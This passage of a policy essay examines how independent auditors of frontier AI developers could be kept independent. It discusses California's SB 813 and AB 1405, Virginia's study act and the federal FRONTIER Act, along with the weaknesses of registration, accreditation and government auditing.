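| The developer signs a contract for several years | The developer cannot drop the auditor after one bad report | A poor auditor also stays, and the pressure returns near renewal |

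Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, and explore licensing evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A pool removes each auditor's dependence on a single company. But if three or four developers supply most of the money, auditors may still avoid upsetting them.

Insurers have supported safety testing before. An insurance investigator founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and insurers, who paid for fire damage, backed it. Frontier AI differs because the worst accidents could cost far more than any policy would pay. If a policy covers $100 million and an accident costs $1 billion, the insurer bears only a tenth of the loss and will want correspondingly less auditing.

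Having a regulator assign auditors has the best evidence behind it, from the Gujarat study, but it requires many auditors. If only five organisations can audit a frontier developer, and three have advised it or recently employed its staff, the regulator has two left to choose from. A more practical first step would be to let developers choose their auditors, but have somebody else repeat a random part of the work.

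### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The first creates a title that auditors can apply for, and the second creates a register.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first law. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for naming auditors as "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending them or taking the title away. The agency must set up working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards and develop the criteria and procedures.

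A verification organisation may charge a developer market rates, but its payment may not depend on the audit's result. This rule doesn't address the auditor's hope of winning next year's contract, which can influence the audit without any written term.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. Companies may still want an audit, because one performed under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. An earlier version of the bill would have set up a commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, and the final law has no commission. The law therefore covers who may call themselves a verification organisation in much more detail than what a system must do to pass.

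The second law is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029, under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Auditors must give the agency any certifications they have and a description of their methods. They must keep their evidence for ten years and state in each report what they could not examine.

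AB 1405 also sets rules on independence:

- Auditors may not audit their own work, such as a control they designed.
- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

The last rule is weak because an auditor can accept a job with the client as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months.

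Auditors may also have no time to earn California's new title before the first audits under Illinois's law begin on 1 January 2028. California's criteria need not be ready until that day, and its register becomes compulsory a year later.

### Virginia's study and the bills in Congress

NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed Illinois's audit requirement, suggested that the state first study whether qualified auditors existed. Virginia has taken a similar approach. Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for verification organisations, reports that HB 797 and its Senate companion bill passed by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, and that the governor had signed them by 13 April.

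The act required a legislative commission to examine whether a framework for such organisations is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The commission had to consider whether risk can be measured, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It had to study licensing only if it recommended a framework. The state set aside $25,000 for the work (Virginia General Assembly, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026), which is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate for one basic audit of a frontier model. That is enough to review existing research, but not to test whether auditors can do the job. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the law works as intended.

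Federal plans are more ambitious but at an earlier stage. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would have a federal centre license and discipline verification organisations. Large developers would have to hire one of these organisations twice a year. Obernolte and Trahan then sponsored the FRONTIER Act with four others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises it as requiring independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary with the developer's size. OpenAI supports the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

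LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Bills that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The FRONTIER Act aims to replace a patchwork of state rules, so the state systems might not last long if Congress passed it or a successor.

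### Would a register improve audits?

A register can make a poor auditor look official. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. AB 1405 has no entrance examination. It requires the members of an audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency need not check this before registering the auditor. The state's website must say that registration is not an endorsement, but auditors must also display their registration number in advertisements, where customers may easily mistake it for one.

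A stricter alternative is accreditation, where an outside body regularly examines an auditor's methods and competence. Certifiers of AI management systems are already accredited this way, but the arrangement has failed elsewhere. TÜV Rheinland, a German firm with official approval to assess medical devices, certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants. PIP knew when the assessors were coming and hid the cheap industrial silicone it was using. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010. Some of an auditor's audits therefore need to be checked, as well as its qualifications.

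AB 1405 does not provide for routine checks of that kind. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, and can then remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. New York relied on complaints to enforce its hiring law and found almost no violations. Complaints may work slightly better under AB 1405, which protects auditors' employees who report violations, but a lenient auditor and a satisfied client both have reasons not to complain.

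The ban could also stop researchers and journalists from investigating AI, though the statute is narrower than the Transparency Coalition's description of it as covering any "AI audit". ProPublica's study of COMPAS compared the program's ratings with what defendants later did. It did not assess the company's internal controls, so a similar study would probably fall outside the ban. A nonprofit that used leaked documents to judge whether a developer's controls met state law would be more likely to fall under it, because the law does not define "audit". The agency can adopt regulations and could use them to exempt unpaid research and journalism before 2029.

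Registration could also favour large firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an early version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If auditors split the lower figure equally through fees, 1,000 auditors would pay $5,000 each, but 50 would pay $100,000 each, which a small research group might not be able to afford. The final law may be cheaper to run, and lawmakers could pay part of the cost or charge small auditors less. Accountants also have an advantage, because they can satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

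Losing small auditors is not always bad. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Enron reforms, and that the firms that left had done worse work than those that stayed. In AI, however, some of the most capable evaluators are small nonprofits, and a rule that drives out small organisations could exclude them.

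### Should governments do the audits themselves?

Government auditors would not depend on developers for fees, and they could handle secrets about weapons. A law could also let them demand evidence that private auditors have to negotiate for. The UK AI Security Institute already has staff who can test frontier models.

Public bodies find it hard to match AI companies' salaries, and they often rely on the companies they oversee. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested the US Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI regulation. That agency delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

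Public auditors also differ in strictness. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting some American banks, and *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. New York's city and state reviewers also disagreed about the same hiring audits. A government may be lenient with a developer because it buys the developer's models or wants the developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals. The White House has kept its framework for testing frontier models secret.

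Scarce public staff would be better used to inspect a random sample of private audits, as the PCAOB inspects accountants. Repeating a tenth of the work takes far fewer people than doing all of it, and no auditor would know which part the inspectors would choose. California already has most of what it needs, including a list of auditors and a requirement that they keep their evidence for ten years. But AB 1405 expressly lets the agency investigate only after a complaint, so the state would probably have to amend the law first.
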